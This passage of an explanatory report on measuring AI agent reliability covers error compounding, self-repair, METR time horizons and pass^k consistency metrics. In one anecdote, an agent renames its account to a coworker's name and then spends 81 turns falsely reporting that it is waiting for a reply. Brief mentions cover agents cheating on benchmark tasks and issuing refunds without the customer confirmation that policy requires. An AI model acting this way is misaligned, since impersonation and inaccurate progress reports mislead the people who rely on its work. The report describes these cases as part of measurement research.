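| 90% | about 7 | 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 105 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | about 1,050 |

At high accuracy, each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. This explains the "illusion" in the paper's title. Progress can look slow on short tests, where a score rises from 99% to 99.9%, while the length of task an agent can finish grows quickly. The table also shows that if an agent has to succeed 90% of the time instead of half the time, the longest task it can take on is less than a sixth as long.

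People also use the formula to plan real deployments. The company TinyFish claims in a newsletter that "every agent deployment estimate runs the same arithmetic", but warns that the evidence does not support assuming that the rate is the same at every step or that errors are independent.

### Steps that are not equally hard

When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of completing a task is the product of the success rates at each step, and the hardest steps matter most. Suppose an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time at each of 99 steps but only half the time at one other, such as getting past a login page. It completes the task about 45% of the time. Applying its average success rate of 99.4% to all 100 steps would predict 55%. Perfecting the 99 easy steps would raise its chance of success only to 50%, while making the login as reliable as the other steps would double it to 90%.

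Error rates can also change during a run, and the change can differ between kinds of step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before. In 20 runs it never lost count, and its error rate for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5%. But the rate at which it made its first error in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It missed some codes last seen 150 or more steps earlier and began to flag new codes as repeats.

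A model can be more likely to get the same step wrong when that step is part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave the same model, this time with its reasoning mode on, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Among runs that were correct through step 18, the model went wrong on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the chain ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

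Most of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens, or units of text. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell back to about what it was in the short chains. A second open model also did worse on the same steps in longer chains.

A per-step rate measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate reliability on long ones. These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, but current models also do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on building 3D worlds in code, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The decline was smaller when the model ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, so the scaffold affects how much performance falls on longer tasks.

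### Repairing errors

The formula counts a task as failed even if the agent fixes its mistake a moment later. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, so its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and fixed none.

Repairing 90% of errors is hard, however, because the agent would need to notice about 95% of its errors and fix about 95% of those. Its checks must also leave correct steps alone. If they spoil one correct step in a thousand, the remaining error rate doubles to about 0.2% and the chance of success falls to 82%.

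Real agents repair about half of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using computers and the web. The agents repaired 725 (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. On OSWorld tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. These rates are well below 90% but still make a large difference. An agent that made an error on 1% of steps would complete 58% of 100-step tasks at the lower repair rate and 71% at the higher one.

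Repairing only some errors seems to help much less than repairing all of them. Among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since harder tasks probably cause both more unrepaired errors and more failures. Still, the pattern fits the formula's assumption that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail.

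This assumption is sometimes wrong. In 20.6% of the runs, the agent succeeded with every error left in place, so those errors can't have mattered much to the result. An agent might, for example, misspell a word in notes that nobody will read.

An agent is better able to repair an error when an outside signal, such as a failed test, reveals it. According to the research review in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a model that rereads its own work without such a signal does not reliably correct it and can make it worse.

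Agents also ignore evidence that they do have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

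Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would have let it try again, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

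### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that errors on different steps are independent. In practice errors can cluster, which sometimes makes the formula underestimate how often an agent completes a task. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its runs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 37% completion rate for 100-step tasks. The actual rate is about 57%, because the errors are concentrated in half of the runs.

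The probability that an agent completes a task is the product of its success rates at each step, counting only runs with no earlier error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that multiplying the agent's confidence at each step may not give this probability, because the agent can be unaware of an earlier error.

Sometimes one error causes another. This matters if the agent could have recovered from the first error, or if the work can tolerate a few mistakes, as when sorting a thousand emails, but not if the first error has already ruined the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures how much errors cluster with a "stickiness ratio", the chance of an error right after another error divided by the chance after a correct step. A high ratio does not prove that errors cause errors, because a difficult stretch of a task would also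 produce several in a row. To show a cause, researchers need to vary the earlier errors while keeping the task the same.

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that error rate.

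The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy declined somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone had some effect. It declined further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a pattern of wrong answers. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when some were wrong.

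Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Two possible reasons are that their training rewards correct results and that the history left out their earlier reasoning, so they started each turn fresh. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

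It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning affects agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. But they counted cases where agents kept repeating a failed search or misjudged their own progress, which could have other causes.

An agent can also carry an old error forward without making a new one. Serval added ten to the running count in one of Qwen3-8B's earlier answers, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval repeated the test with a reminder of the correct count before each message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a more realistic test of long data analysis tasks, the most common type of long-horizon error was a step that was correct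 in itself but relied on wrong earlier results.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on 2026 models. The researchers froze tasks at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The models got 66% of the next few items right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

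These results are consistent with self-conditioning. In the running-total task, the total existed only in the history, so correcting the history also corrected the total. When Pakhomov and colleagues cleaned the history, the error remained, but the new model could no longer see evidence of it. Removing past errors from an agent's history is therefore risky unless someone has also undone their effects.

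### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a task that looks hopeless under the formula. The task was a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of making them all correctly is a decimal with about 450 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

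The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and requested each one separately from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request. The requests left out the rest of the history, so the prompt did not keep growing and the model had no long record of mistakes to imitate.

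The researchers then requested each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single vote is right and k is the required lead. With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the model solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. A slightly larger lead can make up for a weaker model. At 99% accuracy per vote, the model would solve the puzzle only 34% of the time with a lead of three, but 99% of the time with a lead of four.

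The researchers also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. The full run had no errors.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. This was true of nearly every move, although one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model got a move right 40% of the time, the correct answer would win the vote 23% of the time, so voting would make an error more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly in their running-total task. One possible reason is that every vote came from a model reading the same long history, including any errors in it.

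The method also needs a task that people or software can divide into small steps whose answers are easy to compare. The puzzle is ideal for this, and a short conventional program can solve it. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and knew the correct answer to every move, so they could measure the model's error rate in advance and use it to choose k.

Office work rarely has steps that are known in advance and answers that are easy to compare. Newton's Dot discovered which documents it needed as it filled in the insurance form. Two good drafts of an email almost never match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they agree, and it could make errors too. Voting on larger pieces of work doesn't solve the problem. Long sequences of steps rarely match exactly, so the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

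### Uses and misuses of the formula

The formula is most useful for working backward from a goal. To complete a 1,000-step task 90% of the time, an agent can leave a harmful error uncorrected on only about one step in 9,500. A test with a few hundred steps cannot confirm a rate that low.

Checking work partway through can reduce the number of steps an agent has to repeat. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would need an average of about 273 steps to produce one flawless run of 100 if it started over after each failed run. If someone checked the work after every ten steps and the agent redid only the faulty blocks, the average would fall to about 111. This assumes that the checks are accurate and that the agent can safely redo the work.

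Predictions from the formula depend heavily on what counts as a step. If each subtask takes 20 clicks, an agent that gets 99% of its clicks right is much less reliable than one that gets 99% of its subtasks right. An agent might also replace all 20 clicks with one short program, which changes both the number of steps and the chance of an error. A per-step rate therefore means little unless whoever quotes it defines a step.

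Some people have used the formula to argue that long tasks are out of reach. Sinha and colleagues compare their simplifying assumptions to those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who titled a 2023 slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An agent's chance of success does approach zero as tasks get longer if its error rate is fixed and it can't repair its mistakes. But the practical limit could be 70 steps or seven million, and developers can raise it by reducing errors or improving repair.

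Models can already complete long chains of dependent steps without voting on each one. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model executing MD5, a function that scrambles data, through 196 dependent tool calls. An uncorrected error along the way almost always makes the final answer wrong. The paper presents its result as evidence against the "p^n wall".

The million-step result also does not show that agents can handle every long task, because its steps were unusually uniform and easy to compare. Error rates per step change with the length of the task, and how often agents correct their errors varies with the agent and the kind of work. Testing an agent on tasks of a given length is a safer way to find out whether it can finish them than extrapolating from short tasks.

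## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests AI agents on tasks that take people from a few seconds to more than a day. It summarizes each agent's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

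A customer who needs an agent to succeed nine times in ten, rather than half the time, has to give it tasks shorter than 27 hours. The estimate of how much shorter depends on how METR combines individual test results into a single number.

### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers first collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and related research. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify the shell script among four files. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

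The researchers then timed skilled people on most of the tasks. These people averaged about five years of relevant experience and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a single slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

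Next they ran each agent about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure. If a task had a continuous score, such as a program's speed, the agent had to match a human level of performance to succeed.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to each agent's results. The formula is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

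Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the agent's results. The formula uses logarithms because task lengths vary so much, and going from one minute to two should count as much as going from one hour to two.

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds of success are (h/t)^β to 1. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. On two-hour tasks its odds are even, so it succeeds half the time. A 24-minute task is a fifth as long, so the odds are 5^0.86 to 1, or about 4 to 1, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes. On ten-hour tasks, the odds are 1 to 4 and it succeeds 20% of the time.

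Kwa and colleagues calculated the error bars by repeating the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of their data, drawing first groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs. The intervals are wide, but much of the error is common to all the agents. If the tasks at some length are unusually hard for AI, for example, every agent's horizon comes out too low. The researchers were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one agent's horizon.

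### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The revised version added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

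Better recovery from mistakes seems to have contributed to this growth. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 had failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failed runs by the later model o1 had that problem. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were also harder.

METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026. The table shows estimates from that set. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a blog post by a METR researcher.

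| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

A model's measured horizon depends on the set of tasks used. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours on the original tasks and 3.6 hours on the enlarged set, a 55% increase. The statistical analysis also affects the estimates. In a post on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) noted that fixing one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR made that correction in March, after it had published the first four estimates in the table.

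The growth rate also depends on the period measured. On the enlarged set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The latest figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. All three are much shorter than the original seven months.

However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models, using a more flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Improving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's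 did. They did not dispute the exponential trend, and outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes.

### Converting a 50% horizon to higher success rates

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert horizons from one success rate to another in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. This is the continuous version of the p^n formula, with minutes in place of steps, and it likewise assumes that one unrepaired failure ruins the task.

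Under this assumption, the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, and success halves with each half-life added to the task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. In general, its chance of completing a task of length t is

p = (1/2)^(t/h).

Solving for t gives h × ln(q)/ln(0.5), the length of the longest task the agent completes with probability q, where h is the 50% horizon. For 80% success, ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The ratio is about 0.15 for 90% success and 0.0145 for 99%.

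Ord found that this constant-hazard model fit METR's original results reasonably well, but cautioned that it might not apply to other sets of tasks. The model predicts that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found METR's published 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

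As an illustration, the next table converts a 27-hour horizon using Ord's model in one column and METR's logistic curve in the other. The curve's slope makes the 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon, a ratio in the middle of METR's range.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
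| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

The 80% row is the most trustworthy because METR has measured that ratio on many models. The 99% row is a long extrapolation with either curve. Still, both curves imply that an agent with a horizon of more than three working days would succeed 99 times in 100 only on tasks of well under an hour.

The two curves also differ for tasks longer than the horizon. On a task five times as long, Ord's constant hazard gives the agent a 3% chance of success, while METR's logistic curve gives it 20%. METR's curve is flatter at both ends, so it predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones than Ord's model does.

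### Why the constant hazard falls short

The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

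Each of those tasks would have roughly a 50% chance of success if a constant hazard applied equally to every task. METR now runs an agent six times on each task, and at those odds all six attempts would have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. For GPT-5, all six had the same outcome on about two thirds of the tasks.

A mixture of tasks can hide a constant hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 20 hours on half the tasks of every length and one hour on the other half. Its average success falls to 80% at about 41 minutes and to 50% at about 3.2 hours. The 50% horizon is then nearly five times as long as the 80% horizon, a ratio within the range METR found.

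Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks is a harder test for the constant-hazard model. They put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. With a constant hazard, GPT-4 would then complete 71% of two-minute tasks and fewer than 1% of 30-minute tasks, a drop that is hard to reconcile with such a small change in difficulty.

Zhao's experiment with arithmetic chains, in contrast, suggests that assuming a constant hazard can overestimate success on long tasks. A small model was far more likely to get the same steps wrong when they were part of a longer chain. This is compatible with METR's results, because the hazard could rise within a given type of task while differences between types flattened the average.

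For someone choosing what to delegate, the differences between tasks may matter more than the conversion. On a particular two-hour job, GPT-5 will quite likely either succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time. The 50% average describes METR's tasks as a group, so it would be a poor guide to that job.

### The choice of 50%

Critics reasonably ask why METR's headline figure uses a success rate that few customers would accept. METR answers that higher rates are much harder to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are difficult to time accurately with humans. A few faulty tasks would also heavily affect the result.

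In a set of 228 tasks, three impossible ones are enough to keep a perfect agent below 99%. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or agents could easily cheat. Kwa and colleagues did not think they could confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

METR also argues that the trend should be similar at any success rate, since 80% horizons doubled every 204 days in the original study and 50% horizons every 207. This supports using the 50% horizon to track progress, but not to judge what an agent can be trusted with today.

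If the trends run in parallel, reliability lags behind capability by a roughly fixed time. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the latest rate. So if an agent can now complete 27-hour tasks half the time, agents should be able to complete them 80% of the time about eight months from now. Reaching 99% would take about 22 months using Ord's conversion, or 28 using the logistic curve. These estimates assume that the current pace continues and that the relationship between the horizons stays the same.

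### Whose hours?

METR timed skilled people who were new to the work. It compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert familiar with a project would need.

Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small number of real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios applied to a 27-hour task, a maintainer could finish it in 1.5 to 5.4 hours. An employer who assumes the horizon measures experienced staff's time could therefore overestimate the agent considerably.

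Using only successful human attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimate. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A failed six-hour attempt is evidence that the task is hard, but METR's average leaves those hours out. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

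The same analysis found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. For a 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate as well.

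### Too few very long tasks

An agent's horizon is hard to measure if the agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks available. METR's January set had 31 tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people successfully on only five of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

The central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the central estimate literally and pointed instead to the underlying results. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 (about three quarters) at least once and four (about a fifth) reliably. These counts show the gap between capability and reliability more clearly than the horizon does.

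METR's November update addressed the shortage of long tasks by adding much longer ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the times humans need for these tasks are also estimates, so the new tasks extend the scale without fully solving the timing problem. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail.

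Cotra questions whether "length" means much beyond a few weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people because each action depends on the last, while a month-long software project usually splits into parts that people can do in parallel. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a whole team instead.

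### Tidy tasks and automatic grading

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, contain everything the agent needs, and have a result that software can check. Much office work has none of these features. For example, no program could have graded the insurance form that Newton's Dot helped with.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both messy and tidy tasks. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. It concedes that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

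Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference would reduce a 27-hour horizon to 16 minutes, so a bookkeeper can't use a software horizon to infer the length of accounting task an agent could handle.

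METR's November update included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization, and that models were improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

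Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tidy tests and real work is enormous. Naam extended METR's trend using a separate index of AI capability and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data were 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of this discrepancy comes from the extrapolation. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would put the 80% horizon at about five hours. That is still 27 times longer than Naam's estimate for OpenAI. The two kinds of task are too different for a precise comparison, but Naam's numbers are a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to everyday work inside a company.

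### Time left alone

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. But METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because the test tasks come mainly from software, require little background knowledge, and leave out most work that involves other people.

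The hours in a horizon are human working hours and measure how difficult a task is. Readers can easily mistake them for the time an agent can safely work unsupervised. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in less than seven hours, but it would still have only a 50% chance of getting it right.

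Like average accuracy, the horizon doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. A user could sensibly leave an agent alone for a weekend to search for a faster algorithm on an isolated computer, because a failed attempt would do little harm, but might not want to leave it alone for five minutes with access to a company's bank account.

An agent can also work for a very long time without doing a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a modest horizon could spend days on them, and even if it got each problem right 99% of the time, it would probably get about ten wrong.

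## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

METR ran GPT-5 several times on the same tasks and got mixed results on some of them. A single attempt at each task would not have shown this. Researchers have to repeat a task to find out whether an agent that completes it once would do so again. Some also reword the instructions or interfere with the agent's tools.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task. Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, is 1 − 0.1^8, or nearly 100%. Pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Both measures are 90% for a single run, but adding runs raises the first, which needs only one success, and lowers the second, which needs every run to succeed.

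In practice nobody knows the true chance of success, so researchers estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second formula is the number of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, divided by the total number of groups of k runs. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of them, and five of those exclude the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success.

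Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48% instead of 33%. This shortcut gives too high a result on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises its fourth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

Researchers calculate pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks. This separates the steady agent, whose pass^8 is 90%, from the erratic agent, whose pass^8 is 43%.

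### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k, which measures how often all k attempts at a task succeed. The paper adapted it from pass@k, a metric from research on code generation that requires only one success in k attempts. One success is enough there because automated tests can pick out the one good program among many bad ones, but one success in eight attempts is no use to a customer who wants a refund.

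In τ-bench, an agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, then talks to a customer played by another language model. The customer might want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed, for example. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the database matches the only correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so repeated runs also test how well the agent handles small changes in conversation.

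This check can miss misconduct. An agent that issues the right refund without getting the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but can still pass.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was just under 25%. A 61% chance of success on every task would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%, so it must have solved a minority of tasks nearly every time. In one of its failures, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the policy allowed only one exchange request per order. The agent submitted the first item alone, which made it impossible to exchange the second.

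Newer models do much better. A revised version, τ²-bench, added telecom support tasks in which the customer also uses tools. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on those tasks. Airline tasks remain harder. On October 22, Claude Fable 5 had the top score in OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* (2026), at 80.2%.

The headline score on these tests is usually an average over single runs, which gives only a range for pass^8. An agent that averages 99.3% must have a pass^8 of at least 94%. An agent that averages 80.2% could have a pass^8 of 17% if it is equally likely to succeed on every task, or 80% if it always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest. The telecom score is therefore good evidence of consistency on those tasks, while the airline score could come from a consistent agent or an inconsistent one.

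*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, runs each task three times and reports the ratio of pass^k to the average success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent succeeds every time on each task it solves at least once. Over eight runs, it would be 1 for the steady agent and 0.48 for the erratic one.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rerunning a task under the same conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also tested what happens when conditions change and how much harm failures do. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

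Each agent attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. The agents did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
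- **Faults.** Software made tool calls go wrong with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out or returning a server error.
- **Formats.** The tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or under renamed fields.

Their main measure of consistency is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. The score is 0 when p is one half, where results vary most, and 1 when every run has the same result. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds four times scores (1.6 − 1)^2, or 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The researchers average these scores over all tasks.

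An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results never vary. The researchers intended this because they wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't simply reward capability. The next table compares this measure with the others, using each agent's true chances of success.

| Agent | Average success | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
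| Erratic: 90% chance on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Hopeless: always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The consistency score also measures how much an agent's types of action, their order, and its cost vary between runs. A company that pays for 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task will find it hard to budget, even if both succeed.
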